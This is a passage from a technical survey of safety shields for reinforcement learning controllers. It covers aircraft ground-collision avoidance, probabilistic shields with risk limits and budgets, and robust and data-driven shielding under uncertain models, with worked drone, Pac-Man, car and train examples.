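Circling also uses fuel. If the model includes the fuel level, an aeroplane can't circle forever, so the induction has no permanently safe state to end in. The designer can accept a guarantee for a limited time, or require that a runway always be within reach. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports on a system of the second kind, which can land a light aircraft in an emergency. The system's record contains one real activation, which succeeded.

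A backup can also be temporary. In *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues (2018) developed the SHERPA algorithm for an agent that has no safety function covering all states and no exact model. The agent has only ranges for its dynamics, and can sense fatal states only when they are near. As it explores, SHERPA searches for temporary backups that are safe for all dynamics within those ranges. In simulation, it kept a simplified quadrotor out of dangerous states. Mannucci and colleagues also developed OptiSHERPA, a version for more complex dynamics, and used it to control the altitude of a simulated aircraft.

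### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

The best evidence that this kind of check works outside the laboratory comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out or become disoriented. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

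Auto GCAS uses the simulated backup check with a single recovery manoeuvre as the backup. It continuously predicts the path that manoeuvre would take and compares it with stored terrain data. When the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

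In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Preventing collisions was the third priority in the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore needed to know when an activation counts as a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers concluded that an activation is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would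 still clear the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time, so the prediction has to be accurate.

The requirements also leave deliberate gaps in the protection, because the system can't protect pilots who refuse to use it. Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or after a failure in a subsystem it depends on. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety buffer for low flying or turn the system off. In all these cases the aircraft may enter a state it can't recover from, so the induction no longer applies.

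In a November 2022 count reported in *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (Cremedas, 2022), the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 15 people and 11 F-16s, as well as F-22s in three further incidents. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, considered only one of the F-22 incidents a definite save. Other counts differ slightly; The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) gives 12 F-16s and three F-22s for 2022. None of these counts measures how often the system failed to act or acted unnecessarily.

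The US Navy has tested a similar system for older F/A-18s, which warns the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes 64 flights between 2023 and 2025, including 16 over desert and mountains to check for false warnings and unnecessary recoveries. The testers saw only minor anomalies, and the aircraft behaved as the simulator had predicted. This is useful evidence for the induction's most important assumption, that the system can accurately predict the recovery. The system can't move the older aircraft's manual throttles, so its recovery has to work with whatever thrust the pilot has set.

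These systems override human pilots, who rarely fly close to the point of no return. A learning agent may go there constantly if that earns more reward, and the override would then depend on the model's accuracy far more often. Bastani, Wabersich and Zeilinger, and Mannucci and colleagues tested their methods on learning agents only in simulation. Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor flights tested projection onto a safe set, so they don't show how well a simulated backup would work with a learned controller in real flight.

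## Shields that allow a small probability of failure

Most of the shields described so far try to rule out failure altogether, which isn't always possible. Sensors and motors occasionally break down, and a breakdown at the wrong moment can crash a drone whatever it does next. A model that leaves out these faults makes actions look safer than they are. But in a safety game where the opponent may break a sensor at any time, every action could end in a crash, so the shield would have to block them all. Könighofer and colleagues suggest giving each fault a probability in the model and using the shield to keep the probability of failure low.

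Such a limit usually has to cover a fixed period, because small risks add up. If every step carries a risk $r$, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ steps is $1-(1-r)^n$. With a risk of one in a thousand per step, this probability is 2% after 20 steps, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.99% after 10,000. It stops growing only if the system can reach a state without further risk, as a drone does when it lands. Otherwise the designer chooses a horizon of $h$ steps, which could be the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

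### Limiting the risk ahead

The usual probabilistic shield assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after its next action. It allows the action if, on that assumption, the probability of failure within $h$ steps is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. To check this, an algorithm computes $x_h(s)$, the lowest achievable probability of reaching an error state within $h$ steps of state $s$. This is always 1 in an error state. In every other state,

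$$x_0(s) = 0, \qquad x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

The sum is the risk of taking action $a$ now and the safest actions afterwards. The shield allows $a$ if this risk is at most $\varepsilon$. The computation resembles the backward algorithm for safety games, but it averages over an action's outcomes instead of picking the worst one. Its running time is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

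Suppose the drone has to fly through a narrow alley where it can't turn back, and each move carries a 5% risk that a gust blows it into a wall. The total risk of a crash is 5% for an alley of one move, $0.05 + 0.95(0.05) = 9.75\%$ for two moves and 14.3% for three. With a threshold of 10% and a long enough horizon, the shield lets the drone into an alley of two moves but not one of three. With a horizon of two steps, it lets the drone into an alley of any length, because it only counts the risk of the first two moves, which is at most 9.75%. In an alley of ten moves, the drone would then have a 40% chance of crashing.

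If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows only those that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

### Taking the same risk again and again

Another problem remains even with a longer horizon. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate it with a four-step task. At each step, the agent chooses between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which causes a failure with probability 0.1. The probability of failure over the whole task should not exceed 0.1.

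At the first step, the shield allows B because the total risk would be exactly 0.1 if the agent chose A from then on. If the agent gets through, the shield allows B again at the second, third and fourth steps for the same reason. An agent that chooses B every time fails with probability $1-0.9^4 \approx 0.344$, more than three times the limit.

The shield could forbid B, but in other models a rule that strict would leave the agent with no allowed action, even though safe policies exist. It could also allow B only once. Permissive policies work this way, but Könighofer and colleagues object that such policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of past risks that did no harm. Könighofer and colleagues prefer the simple shield and accept that it can exceed the limit.

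Whether this is acceptable depends on the purpose of the limit. An operator who sends out 1,000 drones and can accept losing 100 needs a shield that counts past risks toward the limit. With the simple shield, the expected loss could be 344 drones.

The simple shield can still be useful. In the windy simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, it let the drone fly between the buildings with thresholds of 3% and 5%. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training, but they don't bound the crash rate per flight. A move on which one gust could push the drone into a wall has a 5% risk, so the 5% shield may allow several such moves in a row.

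### Comparing each action with the safest one

An earlier design always leaves the agent at least one action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead of with a fixed limit. Their shield allows action $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(a) \le \min_{a'} \text{risk}(a'),$$

where the risk again assumes the safest behaviour afterwards. With $\delta=1$ the shield allows only the safest actions, with $\delta=0.5$ it allows up to twice the lowest risk, and with $\delta=0$ it allows everything. An operator can change $\delta$ while the system runs. Jansen and colleagues lower it temporarily if the agent stops making progress.

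However, a ratio doesn't limit the risk itself. If the safest action has a 40% risk of failure, $\delta=0.5$ permits an action with an 80% risk. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk, unless $\delta=0$. Jansen and colleagues point out that a sequence of bad choices can make failure very likely. They considered a stricter rule that assumes the worst possible later choices, but it could block every action.

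They tested the shield on Pac-Man, a game in which the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from games in smaller mazes, and the shield looked ten steps ahead. The agent gained 10 points per dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it. The table shows results over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
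|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts the agent still rarely or never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon was too short to keep the agent from being encircled. The agent was also very simple and chose its moves based on three features, such as the distance to the nearest dot.

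In a simulated warehouse, a forklift truck had a shield only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The share of successful runs rose from 16% without a shield to 31% with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more crossings made little further difference.

### Why a shield can't be fully safe and fully permissive

With a limit of zero, a shield can guarantee safety and still leave every safe policy unchanged. Heck, Macák and colleagues, in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, examine whether this is also possible with a limit $\nu$ above zero. They define two properties:

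- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded system fails with a probability of at most $\nu$.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if the agent's own policy already fails with a probability of at most $\nu$, the shield never changes its choices.

They prove that, for every $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield has both properties. For $\nu=0.5$, one can picture the model as a drone that a gust carries into a left or a right cell with equal probability. In either cell, the drone can land safely or try a shortcut that always ends in a crash. Consider three agents:

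| Agent | In the left cell | In the right cell | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | shortcut | shortcut | 1 |
| Left-only | shortcut | land | 0.5 |
| Right-only | land | shortcut | 0.5 |

A safe shield has to stop the reckless agent in at least one cell. If it does so in the left cell, it also stops the left-only agent, whose policy is within the limit, because the two agents have behaved identically up to that point and propose the same action. If the shield stops the reckless agent in the right cell instead, it also stops the right-only agent.

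The probability of failure depends on what the agent would do in both cells, but the shield observes only one of them in any run. This doesn't matter when the allowed probability of failure is zero, because a risky action on a single path then makes the whole policy unsafe.

### Assuming the best or the worst about other paths

A shield therefore has to assume something about the paths that the current run didn't take. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would act as safely as possible on those paths. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken, called the incurred risk:

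$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big[\,Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\,\big].$$

Here $V_{\min}(s)$ is the lowest achievable probability of failure from state $s$. $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ is that probability if the agent first makes the choice $d$, which may be a random mixture of actions, and then acts as safely as possible. The shield weights the extra risk of the choice, $Q_{\min}(s_k,d) - V_{\min}(s_k)$, by $\Pr(h_k)$, the probability of the path that led to state $s_k$. It allows the choice if the total of these weighted risks stays at or below $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state.

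The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on all other paths. It uses the highest probabilities of failure, $V_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$, and measures how much safer the agent has been than it could have been. It allows a choice only if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big[\,V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k,d_k)\,\big] \ \ge\ V_{\max}(s_0) - \nu,$$

and otherwise restricts the agent to the safest actions.

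In an example by Heck and colleagues, the agent faces three risks in a row, each with a 0.1 probability of failure. It can skip the first two but not the last, so the total probability of failure is at least 0.1 and at most $1-0.9^3 = 0.271$. The limit on this total is 0.2. The agent's policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the first risk.

- If the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, it fails with probability $0.5(0.19)+0.5(0.1)=0.145$. The incurred risk is therefore 0.045. This is below the permitted $0.2-0.1=0.1$, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss.
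- If the agent takes every later risk, it fails with probability $0.5(0.271)+0.5(0.19)=0.2305$. This is 0.0405 below the maximum, but the pessimistic shield requires $0.271-0.2=0.071$, so it blocks the coin toss.

Either decision can be wrong. If the agent would have skipped the second risk, its policy was safe and the pessimistic shield blocked it needlessly. If the agent always takes the second risk, it exceeds the limit, but the optimistic shield never stops it. The running total reaches $0.045+0.45(0.09)=0.0855$ if the agent took the first risk and $0.045+0.5(0.09)=0.09$ if it skipped it, both below the limit of 0.1. The policy's actual extra risk is $0.045+0.0405+0.045=0.1305$, but no single run includes all three terms.

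Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield is strongly permissive and the pessimistic shield strongly safe. The optimistic shield guarantees only that the choices so far could belong to some safe policy, which is a weak form of safety. The pessimistic shield is only weakly permissive, meaning that it intervenes only when the choices so far could belong to an unsafe policy.

### Building a shield from the agent's own choices

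In the five-state model, the optimistic shield lets the reckless drone crash every time, while the pessimistic shield never permits a shortcut. A better compromise permits the shortcut in one of the two cells. This shield respects the limit of 0.5 and couldn't allow any more policies without breaking it. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated. They prove that a saturated shield always exists if the limit is achievable, but there can be many, and each suits different agents. The general proof doesn't show how to compute one.

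The algorithm therefore builds a shield step by step from a record of the agent's choices. At first, the shield allows only the safest actions. For each choice in the record, the algorithm adds a permission and computes the probability of failure under the most dangerous policy that the shield would now allow. It keeps the permission only if this probability is at most $\nu$. As the record grows, the result approaches a saturated shield. Which actions the shield permits depends on the order of the record. If the left shortcut comes first, the shield permits it and then has to reject the right one.

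The algorithm can also start without a record and collect one while the system runs. It updates the shield between runs, so the shield blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may allow it in a later run. Updating the shield during a run would be unsafe. The shield would let a drone take the left shortcut after it entered the left cell, or the right shortcut after it entered the right cell. Each updated shield would be safe if used from the start, but the reckless drone would crash every time.

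Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor, a power management problem and two drone deliveries. The table gives their results for an agent trained only to maximise reward, with a limit of 20%. After the first column of results, each cell gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Task | Failures without shield | Zero-risk shield | Shield allowing a fixed extra risk | Shield built between runs |
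|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 94% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 6.2%; 87% |
| Smaller drone delivery | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 54% |
| Larger drone delivery | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 19.7%; 73% |

The shield with a fixed extra risk is a variant of the one by Jansen and colleagues that uses a difference instead of a ratio. It exceeded the limit in two tasks. In the larger drone delivery task, it stayed within the limit and allowed more choices than the shield built between runs, but it does not guarantee this. The original ratio version blocked every risky action because zero risk was achievable in all four tasks. The pessimistic shield was similarly strict.

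A tighter limit reduced the benefit. With a 5% limit, the shield built between runs allowed 25% of the choices in the smaller drone task, compared with 21% for the zero-risk shield. When the agent moved at random in that task, the shield allowed almost no extra choices, even with a 20% limit. This is probably because a random agent seldom repeats the same long history, so permissions from earlier runs were of little use.

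A shield that considers only the current state can apply what it has recorded in more situations. For a random agent in the power management task with a 5% limit, such a shield allowed 99% of choices, compared with 83% for the shield built between runs. But for the reward-maximising agent in the smaller drone task with a 20% limit, it allowed 24%, compared with 54% for the shield built between runs.

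The shield built between runs handled at least 700 decisions per second, which is fast enough for many systems. But the experiments don't show how well an agent would learn with it, because Heck and colleagues used agents with fixed policies and counted the choices the shield allowed, not the rewards.

### Letting the agent divide a risk budget

The shields above have to guess what an agent would do on other paths. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the agent provide some of this information. At each step, the agent has a budget $q$, the highest probability of failure it may still incur. It starts with the overall limit $p$. When it chooses an action $a$, it also assigns a new budget $q'(s')$ to every state that could come next. The assignment has to meet two conditions:

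$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,q'(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s') \ \text{ for every } s'.$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of failure from $s'$, and equals 1 in error states. The first condition stops the expected budget from growing. The second ensures that each state receives enough budget for the agent to continue. After the move, the agent keeps the budget it assigned to the state it reached.

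The shield is safe because the budget, averaged over all possible runs, never exceeds $p$. Every run that enters an error state has a budget of 1 at that moment, so the probability of such runs is at most $p$. This holds for any number of steps, so the shield needs no horizon. But if a system faces a risk at every step forever, $\beta$ is 1 everywhere and no limit below 1 is achievable.

In the four-step task with a limit of 0.1, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it chooses B, the failure state needs a budget of 1 and occurs with probability 0.1. That uses up the whole budget, so the next ordinary state gets 0 and the agent can choose only A from then on. If the agent chooses A first, it can keep the full 0.1 and take the risk once, at whichever step is most useful. An agent with a budget of 0.05 could choose B with probability 0.5.

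An algorithm has to compute $\beta$ in advance from the known probabilities. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly applies the dynamic program above and approaches the correct values from below. An underestimate would let the agent assign too little budget to a state, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a version that also computes upper bounds.

### Why budgets avoid the impossibility result

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy under their shield achieves as much reward as the best of all safe policies, including those that depend on the past. Such dependence may be necessary because the agent discounts later rewards but not later failures. The budget stores the information about the past that such a policy needs. With an approximate $\beta$, the best reward under the shield approaches the optimum as the approximation improves, provided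 that some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires.

A follow-up, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), proves under mild assumptions that the shield admits only safe policies and is permissive enough to admit all of them, even if the model gives only ranges for the probabilities. This looks like the combination of properties that Heck and colleagues proved impossible.

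The five-state model shows why there is no contradiction. Before the gust, the agent has a budget of 0.5 and must divide it between the two cells so that

$$0.5\,q'_{\text{left}} + 0.5\,q'_{\text{right}} \le 0.5.$$

Taking a shortcut requires a budget of 1. The left-only agent assigns 1 to the left cell and 0 to the right, and the right-only agent does the opposite. The shield leaves both policies unchanged. The reckless agent can't assign 1 to both cells. If it assigns 1 to the left, the shield can safely let it take the shortcut there, because that assignment already rules out the shortcut on the right.

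The agent must therefore set a maximum risk for each branch, including those it may never visit, before chance decides which one it enters. It does not have to choose its actions in advance. If it assigns 0.5 to each cell, for instance, it can still decide after the gust whether to land or to toss a coin between landing and the shortcut.

The two results also use different notions of permissiveness. When the agent proposes only actions, Heck and colleagues require one shield to leave every safe policy unchanged. With budgets, the shield only has to admit each safe policy under some division of the budget, which may differ between policies. If a designer fixed the division in advance, the impossibility result would apply again. For example, assigning the whole budget to the left cell would block the right-only agent.

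A budget shield needs something to choose the budgets, normally the agent during training, so an engineer can't just put one around a finished controller that proposes only actions. Poor budget choices don't make the system unsafe, but they can waste the budget on branches where the agent gains nothing from taking risks. The shield that Heck and colleagues build between runs is easier to add to an existing controller.

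### What budgets cost during learning

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimisation in six simulated environments, with limits on the probability of failure from 0.1% to 5%. The largest environment, a version of Pac-Man with one ghost, had a safety model with more than 100,000 states. The shielded agents stayed within the limits throughout training. They also earned significantly more reward than agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two methods that account for safety separately from reward. The agents trained with those methods appeared to learn the safety constraint but did not optimise the reward.

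The comparison is limited because training lasted only 25,000 to 500,000 steps, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspect that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian converge slowly when the safety requirement is very strict. The shielded agents also started with a model of the dangers.

Shielded agents usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded ones, partly because they had to learn to choose budgets as well as actions. The difference was much larger in two grid worlds where the agent had to get past lava and moved in a random direction 4% of the time. The unshielded agent almost immediately learned to go straight ahead. That route was too risky under a limit of 1%, and the shielded agent took much longer to find the bridge in one world and the way around the lava in the other.

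The limit applies to each run separately, because the agent receives a new budget at the start of each one. With a limit of 1%, 10,000 training runs could still produce 100 failures on average. This may be acceptable in a simulator but not for a real drone. For a drone, the designer would need a much lower limit or a single budget for the whole training period.

The guarantee also requires knowing the correct probabilities of all transitions that affect safety. *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar budget but estimates the cost of each action from experience, so the agent may exceed the limit, but only by a margin that depends on how accurate the estimates are.

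## Learned models and incomplete observations

The main objection to shielding is that every proof holds only relative to a model, and the people who most need a shield often don't have a good model. A drone's designer may know which moves are possible but not how often the wind interferes. The equations of motion may be wrong, for instance because nobody measured the draught between two buildings. Or the model may be correct, but the drone can't tell exactly where it is. Each gap needs its own remedy, and each remedy gives a weaker guarantee than a correct model and perfect sensors would.

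### Estimating probabilities from samples

The simplest way to estimate unknown probabilities is to count outcomes. If 50 of 1,000 moves through an alley end in a collision with a wall, the estimated risk per move is 5%. At that rate, a shield with a limit of 10% lets the drone into an alley of two moves, as in the previous section. If the true risk per move is 6%, the total risk is 11.6%, which exceeds the limit.

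Robust shielding replaces the single estimate with a range. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample every action in every state and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for each possible next state, which contains the true probability with a chosen confidence $1-\tau$. With $\psi$ possible transitions, all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least $1-\psi\tau$. If none of $N$ samples led to a particular state, its interval runs from 0 to $1-(\tau/2)^{1/N}$. In a model with 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, the upper limit on the crash risk is 10% after 100 samples without a crash and about 0.05% after 20,000.

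The shield then assumes that an opponent picks the probabilities from these ranges. Write $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ for the set of distributions that fit the ranges for action $a$ in state $s$. The robust Bellman operator is

$$(\mathcal{B}\beta)(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is an error state} \\ \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

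Any function $\beta$ between 0 and 1 with $\mathcal{B}\beta \le \beta$ in every state is an upper bound on the risk that remains if the agent acts as safely as possible and the opponent picks the worst probabilities. The shield can exist if this bound at the start is at most the permitted risk $p$. The agent divides a violation budget among the next states, as in the previous section, but now the expected budget must not grow even under the worst distribution. If the range for each move in the alley is 3% to 7%, the worst total risk is 13.5%, and the drone has to stay out.

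Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield is sound, meaning every policy it admits stays within the limit $p$ for every model in the set. If the true model is in the set, the real system does too. Optimality means that the agent can get as much reward under the shield as with any policy that is safe for every model in the set. This comparison excludes policies that are safe in reality but not in the worst model, so the agent can still lose reward under a shield built from little data. The proven bound on this loss shrinks as the ranges narrow.

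The 95% confidence applies to the sampling that produced the ranges, not to each run. If unlucky sampling produced a range that excludes the true value, that range is wrong in every run, and the limit may fail in all of them.

Counting also can't prove that a transition is impossible, however many samples lack it. The designer has to either know which transitions exist or assume that each one has at least some minimum probability, which doesn't come from the data. Under that assumption, enough samples will include any transition that exists, with the chosen confidence.

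Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields on two variants each of a media-streaming task, Pac-Man and a grid world with bombs, using 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. Shields built on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met that level in every case where they could be built. On the slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet it. With more samples, rewards came close to those of a shield built on the true probabilities.

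They evaluated safety on only 15 episodes at a time, though, and a policy that fails 5% of the time would pass all 15 almost half the time. The proof is therefore stronger evidence for the robust shield than the measured rates are. The method also needs samples of dangerous actions, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took from a simulator. Collecting them on a real drone would cause the crashes that the shield is meant to prevent.

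### Growing a safe set and certifying it separately

Sampling every action in every state is impossible when the state is continuous. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* therefore assumes that transition probabilities are a linear function of known features of the state and action, so data from one state carry information about others.

The method looks for a set from which some policy can keep the system inside for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. For a candidate set $\Omega$, it works backwards from the last step, starting with $\tilde p_N = 1$ inside the set and 0 outside. For each state in $\Omega$, it computes

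$$\tilde p_j(x) = \max_u\ \big[\,\hat\theta_j^{\top}\phi(x,u) - \beta_j\,\sigma_j(x,u)\,\big],$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Here $\phi$ lists the features, and the first term is a least-squares estimate of the probability of staying in the set from then on. The second term subtracts a margin that grows where there are few similar data. The algorithm discards every state where $\tilde p_0$ is below $1-\epsilon$ and repeats the calculation until the set stops shrinking.

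A set found this way may look safe only because the search fit chance patterns in the data. The method therefore grows a tentative set on one dataset, then repeats the calculation once on an independent one. If every state in the tentative set passes, the shield adopts the set. The probability that an invalid set passes is at most $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the chosen confidence. Each update needs new certification data and adds another chance of error. With $\eta=0.99$, the probability of certifying at least one invalid set in 20 updates could approach 20%.

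One test used a modified version of MountainCar, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the modified version, the car also had to stay within limits on position and speed. Each figure is out of 30 training runs.

| Learning method | Fully safe, no shield | Fully safe, shield | Reached goal, no shield | Reached goal, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
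| DQN | 9 | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| SARSA | 9 | 30 | 23 | 20 |

The shield probably held back the SARSA agent because the car needs momentum to get out of the valley, and building it up takes the car close to the limits. Thirty safe runs are consistent with a true rate of unsafe runs of up to about 10%. The proof doesn't rule out a rate that high, because the experimenters tuned the confidence margin by hand and a car on a hill may not satisfy the linear assumption exactly.

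The method must start with a valid safe set, and it ends or resets the run if the state leaves the current set. That works for a simulated car but not for a drone in the air.

### Checking that the model still fits

If the equations of motion are wrong, more data about how often the wind blows won't help, but a shield can at least check whether the world behaves as the model predicts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) pairs two monitors. As *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the controller monitor ensures that the controller acts safely, as a shield usually does, and the model monitor checks whether the real system still conforms to the verified model.

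Suppose that in a model of a car, full braking slows the car by 5 m/s². After half a second of full braking from 20 m/s, the speed should be 17.5 m/s. If the speedometer shows 18.5, the brakes are slowing the car by only 3 m/s², and the model monitor raises an alarm. As long as the monitor has not raised an alarm, the safety proof applies to what has happened so far.

However, the alarm may come too late. A shield that relies on the model lets the car get within 40 metres of the wall before braking, but at 3 m/s² the car needs 67 metres to stop. The error can be detected only once the car brakes, and the car hits the wall at about 12.6 m/s. A designer can reduce this risk by adding a safety margin or by testing the brakes well before the car needs to stop.

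After an alarm, Fulton and Platzer's agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to states that the model describes. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes the safety of this recovery as an experimental observation. It adds that later work by Fulton and Platzer makes a proof possible if the designer supplies several candidate models, at least one of which is correct.

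### Safe sets that respond to surprises

Instead of waiting for a definite contradiction, a filter can keep track of how much it should trust its model. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, treat everything missing from the equations as an unknown disturbance $d(x)$ that depends on the state. They estimate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a mean $\bar d(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ at every state, with more uncertainty far from the data. For a single disturbance, the filter assumes that

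$$d(x) \in \hat{\mathcal{D}}(x) = [\,\bar d(x) - z\sigma(x),\ \bar d(x) + z\sigma(x)\,],$$

where $z \approx 1.96$ gives 95% confidence at each state. Reachability analysis then computes the value function $V$ and the safe set against the worst disturbance in this range.

Recomputing $V$ can take seconds or minutes, so the filter also needs a quicker response. After each measurement, it updates the probability $\lambda(x)$ that the disturbance at the current state lies within the assumed range. The learner keeps control only while $V(x) > 0$ and $\lambda(x)$ is above a threshold. If the measurements stop matching the model, the safe controller takes over even when the state is well inside the safe set.

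This quick check gives only a local guarantee: when the safe controller acts, $V$ doesn't fall at that moment, with probability at least $\lambda(x)$. Fisac and colleagues also prove a stronger result about contours around the safest states, each made up of all the states where $V$ equals some non-negative number $\alpha$. If the assumed range is correct everywhere on one such contour, the safe controller can keep the system inside it forever, even if the model is wrong elsewhere. A filter could therefore intervene when the probability that such a contour exists becomes too low. But this requires computing a joint probability over a whole contour, and numerical methods could handle only about 25 points, so the flight experiments used the local check.

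In indoor flights, a quadrotor had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 metres. In the first flight, the learner started in mid-air with all its parameters at zero and immediately let the quadrotor fall. The safety controller, which used a fixed, cautious model, applied full thrust in time to prevent a crash. After about a minute of learning and frequent overrides, the quadrotor roughly followed its target path, and it never crashed.

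In the second flight, the filter updated its model from data. The model it computed after 10 seconds was too optimistic, and the measured disturbances soon approached the edge of the assumed range. The safe controller then kept the quadrotor away from the floor until a better model, based on 20 seconds of flight, was ready.

In the last experiment, someone switched on a fan that the model didn't include. The quadrotor avoided the disturbed air near the floor when it used the confidence check, but hit the ground repeatedly when it didn't. This is good evidence that the local check can catch an unforeseen change, though it comes from one small aircraft and a model with two state variables. Like reachability analysis, Gaussian processes require much more computation as variables are added.

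### One proof for a whole family of models

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a method that does the difficult reasoning before the system starts. An engineer uses a theorem prover to prove once that a shield is safe for any valid bounds on the unknown quantities. During operation, the shield only has to tighten those bounds.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point $e$. A commanded acceleration $u$ produces a real acceleration of $\theta u + \varphi$, with both $\theta$ and $\varphi$ unknown. If $B$ is the strongest braking command, $\underline\theta$ a lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar\varphi$ an upper bound on $\varphi$, the train can always brake at $\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi$ or more. At position $x$ and speed $v$, it is safe if

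$$x + \frac{v^2}{2(\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi)} \le e.$$

Suppose a train is travelling at 20 m/s with $B = 1$ m/s². If the only known bounds are $\theta \ge 0.6$ and $\varphi \le 0.1$, the shield has to reserve 400 metres for braking. Once measurements show that $\theta \ge 0.9$, 250 metres are enough. The proof requires that better bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

The unknown can also be a function, such as the effect $f(x)$ of a varying slope on the train's acceleration. Suppose $f$ changes by at most $k$ per metre, and the train has noisy measurements $\omega_i$ taken at positions $x_i$. For non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1,

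$$f(x) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\omega_i + k|x-x_i|\big) + z_\varepsilon\,\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, which is normally distributed, and $z_\varepsilon$ is the number of standard deviations it exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaging 25 measurements equally cuts the noise term to a fifth, but measurements from farther back add more uncertainty about the slope. The agent can learn how to choose the weights, since a poor choice makes the bound loose but not invalid.

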